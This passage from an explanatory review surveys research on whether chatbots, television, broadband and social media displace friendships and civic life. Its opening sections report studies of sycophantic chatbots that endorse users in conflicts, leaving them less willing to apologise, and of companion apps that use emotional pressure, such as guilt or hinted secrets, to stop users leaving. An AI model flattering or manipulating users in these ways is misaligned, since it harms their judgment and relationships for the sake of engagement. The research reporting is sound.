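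They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, 804 and 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the imagined conflicts, approval reduced this willingness more, by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

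One possible reason is that the approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants still rated these replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments therefore compare an AI that approves with one that condemns. No group received neutral advice or no advice at all, so the approving chatbot may have made people less willing to apologise, the critical one may have made them more willing, or both. The experiments also measured only intentions and did not check whether the friendships suffered.

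Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group with no chatbot. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI. Although the AI favoured arguments for the user's side, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A version with extra sycophancy had no significant effect in either direction. People can evidently get useful information from a biased adviser. But none of the decisions involved a quarrel with someone the participant knew, where pride and hurt may make approval harder to discount.

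The two studies also seem to disagree about what users want. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people prefer a moderate amount of approval to very little or a lot. In that case, commercial pressure would keep sycophancy near its current level.

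### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Optimising for time spent can produce behaviour that users don't like. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in short conversations with six companion apps and then say goodbye. They collected 200 farewells from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, never used emotional pressure.

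The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 further messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 further messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as they might with a person.

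An extra minute and a half won't end anyone's friendships, and most conversations with chatbots end without a goodbye. The finding matters more as a warning about usage figures, because a company that judged these replies by time spent would conclude that they worked. De Freitas and colleagues don't show whether the apps' makers wrote this behaviour in, trained it in by rewarding engagement, or let the models pick it up from fiction about clingy lovers. The contrast with Flourish suggests that the makers' aims matter, but a single app is weak evidence.

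### Three meanings of "kind"

A reliably kind companion could be pleasant (warm and patient), approving (on the user's side), or concerned for the user's good, and so willing to say unwelcome things when they would help. People easily tell these qualities apart in each other. They know, for example, that a gruff uncle can care deeply about his niece while a charming acquaintance may not care about her at all.

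Chatbots, too, can be pleasant without being approving. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone of the replies and whether they approved of the user's behaviour. Approval affected people's willingness to repair the conflict, but a warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference. A developer could therefore keep the warmth and remove the flattery. In training, however, the two tend to increase together. Klem and Peters cite research in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an automated judge whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a version trained with criteria that played down those values.

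Concern for the user's good is much harder to train than the ability to win approval, because evidence of whether the AI helped comes late or never. Ratings reward such concern only when the user recognises it immediately. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but someone could be satisfied for years with a chatbot that had gradually replaced their friends.

One might argue that only pleasant and approving companions compete with friends. Easy company can make people seem tiring, and approval can prolong a quarrel. A companion that cared about the user's good would count friendship as part of it, and would encourage the man who hung up on his brother to call him back. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the companion noticing that it is displacing people in the user's life, and on the user taking its advice.

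It also overlooks that a companion could displace people more simply, by being better company. A wise and honest companion might give better advice than most friends and remember more of what the user told it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by a wider margin than they preferred ordinary sycophancy to extra sycophancy, which suggests that usefulness attracts people more than flattery does. Agarwal and colleagues found a link between coaching companions and disrupted daily lives, which suggests the same. Both findings are only suggestive, and the first comes from economic decisions.

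Friends have an advantage that better advice can't remove. Cheng and colleagues showed people identical replies and told some of them that a person had written the text. Those people rated the reply as better, trusted its author more and were more willing to come back. If this preference lasts, an AI would have to be noticeably better than a friend to be equally attractive. But the participants judged only a single reply, and an AI is available at times when a friend usually isn't, such as the middle of the night.

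Even perfect concern for the user would not extend to the user's friends and family. If the man is happier spending his evenings with a wise chatbot, a companion that cares only about him has no reason to consider that his brother now spends those evenings alone. Honest concern would remove the harm done by flattery and clinging, but functional substitution could continue because it doesn't depend on either of them.

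## Did television draw people out of social and civic life?

Television kept people company at home for decades before chatbots existed. It reached different places at different times, so researchers could compare towns and villages that had it with similar ones that didn't.

### Putnam's case against television

The political scientist Robert Putnam made the best-known argument that television weakened community life. In *Tuning In, Tuning Out* (1995), he gathered evidence that Americans had been withdrawing from civic life for more than 25 years. Participation in many associations, from parent-teacher groups to bowling leagues, had fallen by 25% to 50% over two or three decades. Attendance at meetings on town or school affairs fell by 39% between 1973 and 1993. Time diaries suggested that people spent perhaps a quarter less time on informal socialising in 1985 than in 1965, and about half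 as much on clubs and organisations.

Putnam then looked for a cause that fitted the timing. Overwork was unlikely, because people who worked longer hours were more active in civic life. Age was the most useful clue. After adjusting for education, Americans born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 associations each, and those born in the late 1960s to about 1.1. People didn't become more active as they grew older, so Putnam concluded that each generation, beginning with people born in the early 1930s, had started out less civic than the last.

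Television fits this pattern fairly well. About 10% of American homes had a set in 1950 and 90% had one by 1959, so the most civic generation was the last to grow up without it. The fit isn't perfect, though, because someone born in 1932 was already 18 in 1950, when about 90% of homes still had no television.

Putnam also compared individuals. After he adjusted for education, income, age and several other characteristics, people who watched more television belonged to fewer groups and trusted others less, while people who read more newspapers belonged to more groups and trusted others more. Those who read more than average and watched less than average belonged to 76% more civic organisations than those with the reverse habits. He estimated from such differences that four decades of growth in viewing might directly account for between a quarter and a half of the fall in social capital. This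 estimate holds only if watching television causes people to join fewer groups. Putnam thought television was the most likely cause of the decline but said the evidence did not yet prove it.

### Who watches, and what they watch

Comparing individuals has an obvious selection problem. Putnam acknowledged that most studies of viewing and community life compare different people at a single time, so they can't show which affects the other. He also noted the sceptics' view that people who distrust others may prefer to stay in and watch television.

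Another objection is that "television" covers too many kinds of programme. The political scientist Pippa Norris made this point in *Does Television Erode Social Capital?* (1996), a reply to Putnam. According to Shah's summary in *Civic Engagement, Interpersonal Trust, and Television Use* (1998), she found that Americans who watched more television overall took part less in civic life, but those who watched more news and public affairs took part more. Shah also describes a 1997 analysis by Joseph Cappella and colleagues, which found no similar link between news and trust but did find that people who watched upbeat comedies such as *Friends* were more trusting. Shah himself analysed 3,613 questionnaires from a 1995 survey by an advertising agency, and also concluded that the relationship between viewing and community life depends on the type of programme.

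These findings have the same weakness as Putnam's. People who already care about local politics watch more news, and trusting people may enjoy cheerful comedies. But the findings still make his estimate harder to interpret, because he treated every hour of viewing as having the same effect.

Some critics doubted that civic life had declined. A reply in The American Prospect cited surveys in which 34% of Americans said they were active members of a community problem-solving organisation in 1987, up from 31% in 1967. Norris pointed out that researchers comparing advanced democracies had found no uniform decline in voter turnout or confidence in government. Television had spread through all of these countries, so either its effects varied between them or other forces often outweighed those effects.

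### From one Canadian town to 600 villages

Natural experiments provide better evidence. The economist Benjamin Olken notes that Putnam relied on only one in *Bowling Alone* (2000) for evidence of cause. In the 1970s, the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues studied three isolated Canadian communities, including a town they observed before and after it first received television. According to Putnam's summary, people of all ages took part less in social, recreational and community activities after television arrived.

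This avoids the selection problem, but a single town is a small sample. If a popular organiser had moved away or a large employer had closed in the same years, the result could have looked much the same.

Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, compared more than 600 villages in rural, mountainous parts of East and Central Java, Indonesia. Mountains blocked some signals, so neighbouring villages could receive different numbers of channels. Broadcasters place transmitters mainly to serve cities, and villages near cities differ from remote ones in many ways. Olken therefore compared villages within the same district and adjusted for their altitude and distance from towns. He also excluded two areas with extreme reception. Among the remaining villages, the number of channels had no clear relationship to the villages' earlier characteristics, including whether they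 had sports, arts or youth groups in 1990, before private television reached them.

These villages had a busy social life. The average one had about 4,400 people and 179 groups, including Koran study groups, neighbourhood associations, savings clubs and volunteer teams that repaired public facilities. When Olken surveyed them in 2003 and 2004, households received about five television channels, and adults spent around three hours a day on television and radio combined.

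Each extra channel added about 14 minutes a day of viewing and listening, split equally between television and radio. Places with good television reception tend to have good radio reception too, so Olken could not separate the effects of the two. Each extra channel was also associated with about 7% fewer social groups, or 12 fewer in an average village, and adults took part in about 4% fewer types of activity over three months. Attendance at group meetings fell by an estimated 11% per adult based on local leaders' reports and 4% based on adults' own reports, though the 4% estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

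The losses were largest among neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer work on public facilities. Groups that ran a savings club, in which members pay into a pot and take turns receiving it, fell by 14%. Religious, women's and health groups showed no significant decline. Wealthier people cut back on meetings more than poorer people.

Olken found no sign that friends made up for this by gathering around the television. Visits between friends and neighbours also seemed to fall, though the result was not statistically significant in every analysis. The fall was largest for visits to and from households that had no television. He suggests that families with a set may have preferred to stay in and watch. If so, people without a television lost company because of their neighbours' viewing.

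Trust fell as well. About 25% of adults said that people in general can be trusted, and each extra channel lowered that share by around 4 percentage points. Trust in others from the same village fell by about 5 points, from an average of 52%. Trust in immediate neighbours barely changed.

Fourteen extra minutes of viewing and listening a day come to about 21 hours over three months, and adults reported attending about one fewer meeting in that period. If a meeting lasts two hours, organised groups lost about 2 of those 21 hours, a rough diversion ratio of 0.1. The meeting length is a guess, the estimate of lost meetings is imprecise, and lost visits would raise the ratio. Even so, most of the extra viewing and listening must have replaced something other than meetings. The villages still had noticeably fewer groups, perhaps because a savings club or school committee can fold when only a few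 members stop coming.

### When private channels arrived

Villages behind mountains may differ from their neighbours in ways that no survey records, so Olken used a second design that followed the same places over time. Until 1993 most Indonesians outside the capital could receive only the state channel. Private stations then spread unevenly across the country. Olken tested whether participation had changed differently between 1990–91 and 2003 in places where more channels had arrived. This comparison removes the effect of any lasting difference between places, such as a tradition of mutual help.

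Each additional channel lowered the share of people who had taken part in any organisation in the past three months by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 54%. When Olken used a model of how signals travel over terrain to isolate the differences in reception caused by mountains, the fall was 8 points.

This second set of results is less solid than it looks. Each extra channel had only a tiny effect on how many kinds of organisation existed in a village, and the effect was no longer significant in the analysis based on mountains. The channel counts also came from village heads, who were asked only whether a station could be received at all, while the Java survey asked households whether it was clear enough to watch. When Olken repeated the Java analysis with the village heads' counts, he found no significant effect on viewing or on the number of groups. The conclusion therefore depends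 mostly on the Java survey.

The national data also show why arguments from timing, such as Putnam's, can mislead: television can reduce participation even in a country where participation is growing. Between 1990 and 2003 the average number of channels rose from one to about six, yet village organisations became more common. Of the four kinds that the census recorded in both years, the average village had 2.8 in 1990 and 3.2 in 2003. If Olken's estimates are right, the 2003 figure would have been slightly higher without the new channels.

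### Fewer people at meetings, but no worse roads

Putnam's earlier research in Italy had suggested that local government works better where citizens are more engaged. Olken could test part of this idea because every village in his survey was building a road with public money. His team attended the meetings where villagers planned the road and those where the builders had to account for their spending. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what each road had really cost.

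With each extra channel, attendance at these meetings fell by about 3%, mostly among village officials and other insiders. But just as many people spoke, and villagers were no less likely to raise a problem involving corruption or to take serious action over one. The gap between what villages said they had spent and what the engineers estimated averaged about 24%, and it did not widen with more channels. In some analyses it shrank, though this depended on which villages Olken included.

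One explanation is that the people who stopped coming had done little to limit theft. In a separate experiment in the same villages, Olken increased attendance at the accountability meetings and found no significant effect on missing money. A single road project is also a narrow test of government, and it would not reveal any harm from having fewer school committees or savings clubs.

### Television and the vote

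Television may have reduced voter turnout in the United States, though hardly by taking up the time people needed to vote, since voting takes only an hour or so every couple of years. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) uses differences in when television arrived, as some American cities got their first station more than ten years before others. Large, rich cities tended to get stations first, which could distort a simple comparison. But the Second World War and a freeze on new licences from 1948 to 1952 lengthened the gaps between cities for reasons unrelated to voting. Broadcasts also travelled about 100 miles, so rural Newton County in Indiana, which was within range of Chicago's stations, got television before similar counties far from any large city. Comparing such counties removes many of the differences between cities and the countryside.

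Gentzkow found that television lowered turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 2 percentage points per decade after it arrived. His estimate for presidential years was 0.7 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. He calculated that by 1970 television had reduced midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points, about half of the decline since the 1950s. For presidential elections, the reduction was 3.1 points, about a quarter of the decline. Other reasonable versions of the model give a midterm reduction of 4.1 to 9.5 points, and Gentzkow advises a great deal of caution about the exact size. The direction of the effect is more certain, since turnout fell in nearly every subset of similar counties he examined.

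The likely reason is that people learned less about local politics. Network evening news lasted only 15 minutes until 1963 and focused on national affairs, while newspapers and radio covered politics far more. In a survey of the 1952 election, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. They were also 25 points less likely to name an actual candidate for the House of Representatives when asked how they planned to vote. Gentzkow found no such gap in the pre-election answers about candidates for senator or governor, who run statewide. The survey covers a single year, so it is weaker evidence than the changes in turnout.

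Many people had probably learned about local politics from newspapers and radio while looking for something else. Television offered better entertainment, and those who switched lost that political news. This was functional substitution, but people also lost a benefit they hadn't been seeking.

Radio seems to have had the opposite effect on voting. Gentzkow cites David Strömberg's finding that radio increased turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s. Radio carried more politics than early television did, and people could listen while reading a newspaper.

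### Entertainment television in Italy

Almost everyone in Italy could already watch public television when commercial channels arrived. The public broadcaster, RAI, showed mainly news, educational programmes and political discussion. Mediaset, the network the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built in the early 1980s, showed soap operas, cartoons, films and light entertainment, and had no news until 1991.

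*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) uses records of the 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset was using in 1985. The company had inherited them from local stations that joined its network, years before Berlusconi entered politics. Like Olken, the researchers used variation in signal strength caused by terrain, and they compared nearby municipalities. About half the population could receive a good signal in 1985 and nearly everyone could by 1990, so the results measure the effect of a few extra years of commercial television.

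Places with early access gave Berlusconi's party about 1 percentage point more of the vote when he first ran in 1994. A difference lasted through five elections, until 2008. Among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when they first had access, the effect was close to 10 points.

Durante and colleagues found signs of withdrawal from civic life as well as a change in how people voted. People who had early access as children were less interested in politics as adults and took part less in voluntary associations. They also scored lower on tests of literacy and numeracy. Older viewers instead became attached to Mediaset's channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi. The version in the *American Economic Review* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) draws the same conclusions.

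The results for children give some support to Putnam's idea that television changed generations more than it changed individual adults. They also suggest that some effects on civic life take a decade or more to appear.

### Lost time or changed minds?

Television could reduce participation by taking up people's evenings or by changing what they know and want. Olken takes the fall in trust as a sign that it did more than take up time. But a village might become less trusting simply because it has fewer meetings, even if nothing on television changes anyone's opinion of other people. Shah found that taking part in groups makes people more trusting, and that this effect is stronger than the effect of trust on participation.

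Putnam suggested that television's content affects viewers directly, through what is known as the mean world effect. Heavy viewers tend to overestimate crime and think worse of other people, perhaps because television shows so much violence. Most of the evidence compares heavy viewers with light ones, so it could also be that people who already see the world this way watch more television.

The Italian study separates entertainment from news better than any of the others, but it doesn't separate the effect of what people watched from the effect of how long they watched. People with a choice of soap operas and films may have watched for longer than those who had only RAI. No data survive on who was watching Mediaset in the early 1980s, so the researchers could not measure how much viewing increased.

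The effect of television's content is clearest for voting. Gentzkow found that television reduced midterm turnout more in broadcasting areas with many congressional districts, where stations could give each local race less attention. The number of districts made no significant difference in presidential years, when everyone in the area was following the same race. Lost time does not easily explain that pattern. For committees and visits between neighbours, which take up whole evenings, lost time remains the simplest explanation.

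### Places with few channels and places with many

Olken's figures per channel apply only to places with few channels. A sixth channel gives viewers a real alternative, but a household with a hundred would hardly notice one more. The effect per minute is a better guide. Olken estimated that each extra daily minute of television and radio went with 0.44% fewer groups. But this estimate can't be extended to large changes in viewing, because the first few minutes probably replace different activities from the last few. Applied to the full three hours that villagers spent on television and radio, it would imply that villages without either would have had more than twice as many groups.

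Places also differ in how much participation they have to lose. A Javanese village with a group for every 15 adults can lose a dozen groups, which is impossible in a suburb where few people attend anything. Consistent with this, Gentzkow found that television's effect on turnout was about three times as large in the counties with the highest turnout in 1940 as in those with the lowest. He suggests that high-turnout counties had more voters who were close to not voting.

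More channels could worsen the effects of content. When there were only a few channels, people with little interest in politics often saw some news because nothing else was on, but with more choice they can avoid it. Gentzkow found little evidence that Americans were getting more political information from television in the late 1990s than in 1970, although stations were broadcasting much more news.

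A new medium may take less time away from social life in homes that already have many screens. A villager in Java in 2003 probably had few other media to give up, so extra television viewing was more likely to replace a meeting or a visit. Someone who already spends the evening on a phone and a streaming service can make time for something new by cutting back on those.

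## Did the internet and social media reduce time with other people?

Unlike television, the internet was mainly a way for people to reach each other. More than 90% of those who went online on a typical day in 2000 sent or received email. Time online could therefore add to human contact as well as replace it, but the earliest studies found signs of harm.

### The Pittsburgh families

In *Internet paradox* (1998), Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more became lonelier, more depressed and less involved with other people, even though they used it mostly to communicate. The researchers gave every family a computer and an internet connection, so they compared heavier users with lighter ones.

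In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) went back to the families two to three years after they first went online and found that most of the harm had faded. In the later period, depressive symptoms fell among heavier users, loneliness was no longer linked to use, and only stress still rose with use.

The researchers could not tell whether the families had become better at using the internet or the internet had become more useful to them. Few of the families' friends and relatives were online in 1995 and 1996, so going online may have disrupted their existing relationships. If the harm faded because more friends and relatives came online, we can't infer much about AI companions from the recovery, because a chatbot doesn't become a better way to reach friends as more people use it.

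Kraut's team then attempted a randomised trial with 446 people from 216 households that had recently bought a computer or a television. They offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half $225. Within six months, 94% of the households with the offer had gone online, but so had 84% of those without it. The trial failed because so many households without the offer had gone online, so the researchers went back to comparing heavier and lighter users over a year.

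This time the results were mostly good. Heavier users' social circles and face-to-face contact with friends and family grew more than lighter users' did, though the differences were small. Television was the only home activity people cut back on overall as they gained internet access. But heavier users came to know less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there.

Within that average, extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier. The journal version, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, calls this a "rich get richer" pattern. People chose how much time to spend online, so the internet may not have caused either change. But the difference shows how a technology could look harmless on average while the people with the weakest social lives did worse.

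### An hour online, 23.5 minutes less company?

In February 2000, Stanford University announced the results of political scientist Norman Nie's survey of 4,113 American adults. Nie said that the more hours people used the internet, "the less time they spend with real human beings".

Nie and Sunshine Hillygus then studied time diaries. Stanford's business school reported that internet use at home was associated with much less time with friends and family, especially at weekends, but use at work was not (Stanford GSB, 2002). In *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008) added that use at work was associated with less time with colleagues. Their "hydraulic" explanation was that the day has a fixed number of hours, so more time on one activity leaves less for others.

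Nie later estimated the loss from a June 2004 survey of 4,839 people, described in ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time*. The New York Times' *Internet Use Said to Cut Into TV Viewing and Socializing* reports that each hour online went with 23.5 fewer minutes of face-to-face contact with friends, co-workers and family, 10 fewer minutes of television and 8.5 fewer minutes of sleep. The drop in face-to-face contact would be a diversion ratio of 0.39.

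This figure is probably too high. *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online?* (Wallsten, 2011) used American time diaries and found a lower figure, 0.29, even though it covers all other leisure combined. The comparison is rough because Nie also counted contact with colleagues, which isn't leisure.

Even Wallsten's estimate may exaggerate the effect. The American diaries cover one day per person. Someone who happens to go out that evening has less time to browse at home, so people who browsed more that day will tend to have socialized less, even if browsing never keeps anyone at home.

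Gershuny (2002) made a broader criticism of Nie's early work in *Web-use and Net-nerds*, arguing that people are bad at estimating how they spend their time and that comparing users with non-users can't show what changed when the users went online. Gershuny's team asked a national sample in Britain to keep a seven-day diary in each year from 1999 to 2001. Web users spent 46 minutes a day on visits to and from friends, against 54 for non-users, but they spent more time going out (58 minutes against 49) and less on television and radio (135 against 163). When Gershuny followed the same people over time, the apparent harm to sociability disappeared. People who started using the web spent more time on outings, such as trips to the cinema and restaurants.

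Following the same people over time is a much better test than Nie's, but this study could have missed a small effect. Web users spent only 24 minutes a day on email and browsing. Even at Nie's ratio, that would reduce their time with other people by about 9 minutes a day, a difference that is hard to detect among a few hundred users. Many people also declined to take part or dropped out. The telecoms company BT funded the research.

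### A technological mistake in East Germany

After German reunification, the state telephone company laid fibre-optic lines in 213 areas, which held about 11% of East German households. These lines were incompatible with DSL, which later carried broadband over copper telephone wires. Many households there therefore went without fast internet for years, for reasons unrelated to their social lives.

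Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, in *Surfing Alone?*, compared just over 3,000 people inside and outside these areas. Their index of social capital combined cultural outings, time with friends and relatives, volunteering, local political activity and interest in politics. Between 2001 and 2008, people in the glass-fibre areas fell behind the others on this index by 0.11 standard deviations. They were also 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband. If broadband explains the whole gap, its effect on each person who gained it is roughly:

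0.11 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations

The researchers' own estimate, from the full model, is 1.3. An effect that large would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 90th percentile, which is hard to believe. The estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, and the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a very large gain.

Of the separate measures, only interest in politics showed a significant gain from broadband. But people in the glass-fibre areas had been unusually interested in politics in 2001, before broadband arrived, so some of the later decline in their interest may have been a return to normal.

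The study is more convincing as evidence against large harm. None of the estimates from the glass-fibre comparison was negative. In a larger sample from all of Germany, people who got broadband between 2001 and 2008 saw their index scores rise slightly relative to those of people who didn't. Socialising with friends and relatives was the only measure that showed a relative decline, and that difference was not significant. Election records gave the most precise result, since they rule out all but a very small fall in turnout. Deutsche Telekom, which sells broadband, partly funded the research.

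### Distance from the telephone exchange in Britain

*Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) followed nearly 20,000 people and tested whether participation changed differently for those who lived closer to a telephone exchange once broadband took off in 2005. Living closer meant much better broadband, because the signal weakens as it travels along copper wire. Distance had not affected call quality when British engineers laid out the network in the 1930s, and before broadband took off it had no significant relationship with trends in participation.

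The table shows the estimated effect of living 1.8 km closer to the exchange, which gives faster internet. People count as taking part if they belong to an organisation or join its activities.

| Outcome | Average share of people | Relative change | Change per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of six types of organisation | 28.2% | −4.7% | 13 fewer |
| Voluntary service groups | 5.2% | −10.3% | 5 fewer |
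| Political parties | 2.8% | −19% | 5 fewer |
| Trade unions | 15.4% | −3.6% (weak evidence) | 6 fewer |
| Meeting friends at least once or twice a week | 46.0% | No significant change | – |

The 19% fall in political party involvement represents a small number of people, because few were involved to begin with. Geraci and colleagues found no significant effect on involvement in professional, environmental or scouting organisations. Trust, conversations with neighbours and trips to the cinema or theatre didn't change significantly either.

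The result for friends is fairly precise, and makes it unlikely that the share of people who met friends at least once or twice a week fell by more than about 1 percentage point. But this measure would miss someone who went from five meetings a week to two. The survey also asked about friends only until 2008, before most British adults used social media.

Lost time doesn't fully explain the civic results, because belonging to a political party takes almost no time for many members. In a 2002 European survey, 2.8% of British respondents belonged to a party, but only 0.9% had taken part in its activities in the past year. Perhaps people who spent more time online lost interest in politics, or met fewer party members who might have recruited them.

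People who lived 1.8 km closer to an exchange were only about 0.9 percentage points more likely to report having broadband at home, yet their participation fell by 1.3 points. New connections alone can't explain a drop that large. Faster speeds may have changed the habits of people who already had broadband. Geraci and colleagues also warn that many respondents didn't know what kind of connection they had, so the survey may understate the difference in home broadband. Distance from the exchange could also reflect some other local change, although the researchers adjusted for separate trends in each neighbourhood.

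### Why the two countries might differ

Geraci and colleagues suggest that Germans were already more civically engaged than Britons and used the internet differently. In 2005, 61% of British internet users had recently shopped online, compared with 31% of Germans. German users were more likely to study online and considered email more important for keeping in touch. On this view, the internet helped active people organise and distracted those who were less involved.

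This is plausible, but two countries are too few to test it. The surveys also cover all of Germany, while the glass-fibre areas were all in the east. Research that both teams cite found that fast internet reduced voter turnout in West Germany, so national habits can't be the whole explanation.

A simpler reason is that the German study could easily have missed losses as small as the British ones. It had about a sixth as many people, and most of its separate estimates were very uncertain. Its index could also hide a loss, because more theatre trips could offset less volunteering. Timing is a less likely explanation, since the British decline had already appeared by 2008.

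Neither study found that fast internet significantly reduced time with friends, though they agree less about civic life. Geraci and colleagues argue that people protect friendships because they benefit from them directly, whereas much of the benefit of volunteering goes to others. Olken found something similar with television in Java, where neighbourhood associations and school committees shrank but trust in immediate neighbours barely changed.

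### Hall's tests of social media

People use broadband for everything from email to films, so its effects are weak evidence about social media in particular. The communication researcher Jeffrey Hall tested the effect of social media in three ways.

Hall, Kearney and Xing first studied a national panel of 2,774 Generation X Americans, surveyed between 2009 and 2011 as Facebook was spreading through their age group. The researchers measured how often people left the house, visited friends, talked on the phone and attended meetings. Hall said in the University of Kansas' *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact* (2018) that social media had no consistent effect on these activities.

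One exception was that people who had adopted social media by 2009 had less direct contact in 2011. Hall and his co-authors think this was probably a chance result, because adoption had no link with contact in 2009 or 2010. That is a good argument against the idea that social media took up time people would have spent with others, since this should reduce contact straight away. It is a weaker argument against slower mechanisms, such as friends gradually falling out of the habit of calling, and the researchers say the right period for measuring displacement is unsettled.

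They also looked for effects within a single day, texting 116 people five times a day for five days in 2015 to ask what they had been doing in the previous ten minutes. People who had been on social media were no less likely to be talking to someone face to face later that day, or to be in touch with someone close to them. This counts against a quick form of functional substitution, in which half an hour of scrolling satisfies the wish for company that evening. But the study was small, and people chose when to scroll.

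Hall's randomised trial, in which people gave up social media for up to four weeks, removes that choice. Hall and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 72 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and Twitter when they were free to. Without these platforms, they spent more time on several other things:

- 34 more minutes a day working
- 19 more minutes looking after children or other relatives
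- 11 more minutes cooking and cleaning
- 9 more minutes browsing the internet
- 9 more minutes sleeping during the day
- 6 more minutes driving

People spent 108 minutes a day with close friends and family when they were off social media and 113 when they were on it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also spent 7 fewer minutes socialising at work or school when they were off it. Hall and colleagues had instead expected people to talk more to acquaintances in person once they couldn't follow them online. The 7-minute drop may also be due to chance, since it didn't appear among the 69 people observed both on and off social media. In that group, only time spent on work and web browsing clearly increased when people were off social media.

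Some participants felt that their social lives had changed more than their diaries suggest. One wrote that to get a social fix, they had to phone people or "actually go out and interact with people". Others felt cut off because they no longer saw what their friends were doing. Only a minority of participants left useful comments, so these accounts don't show which reaction was more common.

A more serious weakness of the trial is that only 135 of the 232 people who started remained in the analysis. Hall and colleagues removed 31 people for failing to stay off social media, and others for missing too many diaries or answering carelessly. Those who stayed off may have been busier or less attached to their online friends, so the groups were no longer strictly random. With so few people, the trial could also have missed an increase of several minutes a day in time spent with friends.

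### Paying people to leave Facebook

A much larger experiment suggests that Facebook did reduce time with other people. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent more time socialising with friends and family, and more time watching television alone, than those who kept their accounts. Geraci and colleagues read the experiment as evidence that online entertainment can displace meetings in person.

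Where the two trials conflict, Allcott's deserves more weight because it was large enough to detect changes that Hall's could miss. Its result also fits the AI deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which in-person interaction rose. But all of these results are self-reported, and participants who know they have given up Facebook may expect to become more sociable and answer accordingly.

Goodman and colleagues' trial for Meta avoided part of this problem by using an app to track phones, but the app couldn't record whether the phone's owner was having dinner with friends or doing the washing-up. Since 39% of Facebook time went offline, time with other people could have grown by at most that amount.

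Allcott and colleagues, and a separate team led by Roberto Mosquera, also found that Facebook use helps spread political news. Someone who deactivates their account may therefore see more of their friends but know less about politics.

But deactivation can't fully reverse the original change. A person who quits Facebook today doesn't go back to the life they had before joining, because their friends may now arrange parties there. Hall and colleagues also point out that the activities people take up when they quit social media may not be the ones they dropped when they started using it.

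### Do new media mostly replace old media?

Hall suspects that the time people spend on social media came from newspapers, television and web browsing. Discover reports that he and Liu doubt social media caused the long decline in face-to-face socialising. A new medium tends to replace whatever met the same need, a pattern researchers call functional similarity. When television spread in the 1950s, for example, people went to the cinema much less, and children read fewer comics and listened to less radio.

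The evidence on the internet only partly supports this. Television was the one home activity that declined among Kraut's computer and television buyers, and Gershuny's web users spent less time on television and radio than non-users. But in Hall's trial, web browsing took up only 9 minutes, about an eighth of the time people had been spending on social media, and time on television and video games did not increase significantly. Work and chores took up far more of that time. *Where does time spent on the internet come from?* (Vilhelmson, Thulin and Elldér, 2017) likewise found that heavy internet users in a national sample of Swedes spent less time on childcare, cooking, driving and paid work, according to Hall's summary.

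The evidence better supports the broader claim that most time online replaces something other than time with people. That would make the diversion ratio for close friends and family low, though probably above zero. Hall's trial puts it near zero, Allcott's experiment suggests it is positive, and Nie's 0.39 is best read as an upper limit.

This claim applies only to time with close friends and family, not to loneliness, weak ties or civic participation. The introverts in Pittsburgh who used the internet most became lonelier, even as average face-to-face contact grew. There is little evidence on weak ties, since Geraci and colleagues asked only about neighbours and Hall asked trial participants only about people at work or school. Civic participation fell in Britain, where a loss of 5 people per 1,000 amounted to about a tenth of those in voluntary service groups and nearly a fifth of those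 in political parties.

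## What can time diaries tell us about the decline in socialising?

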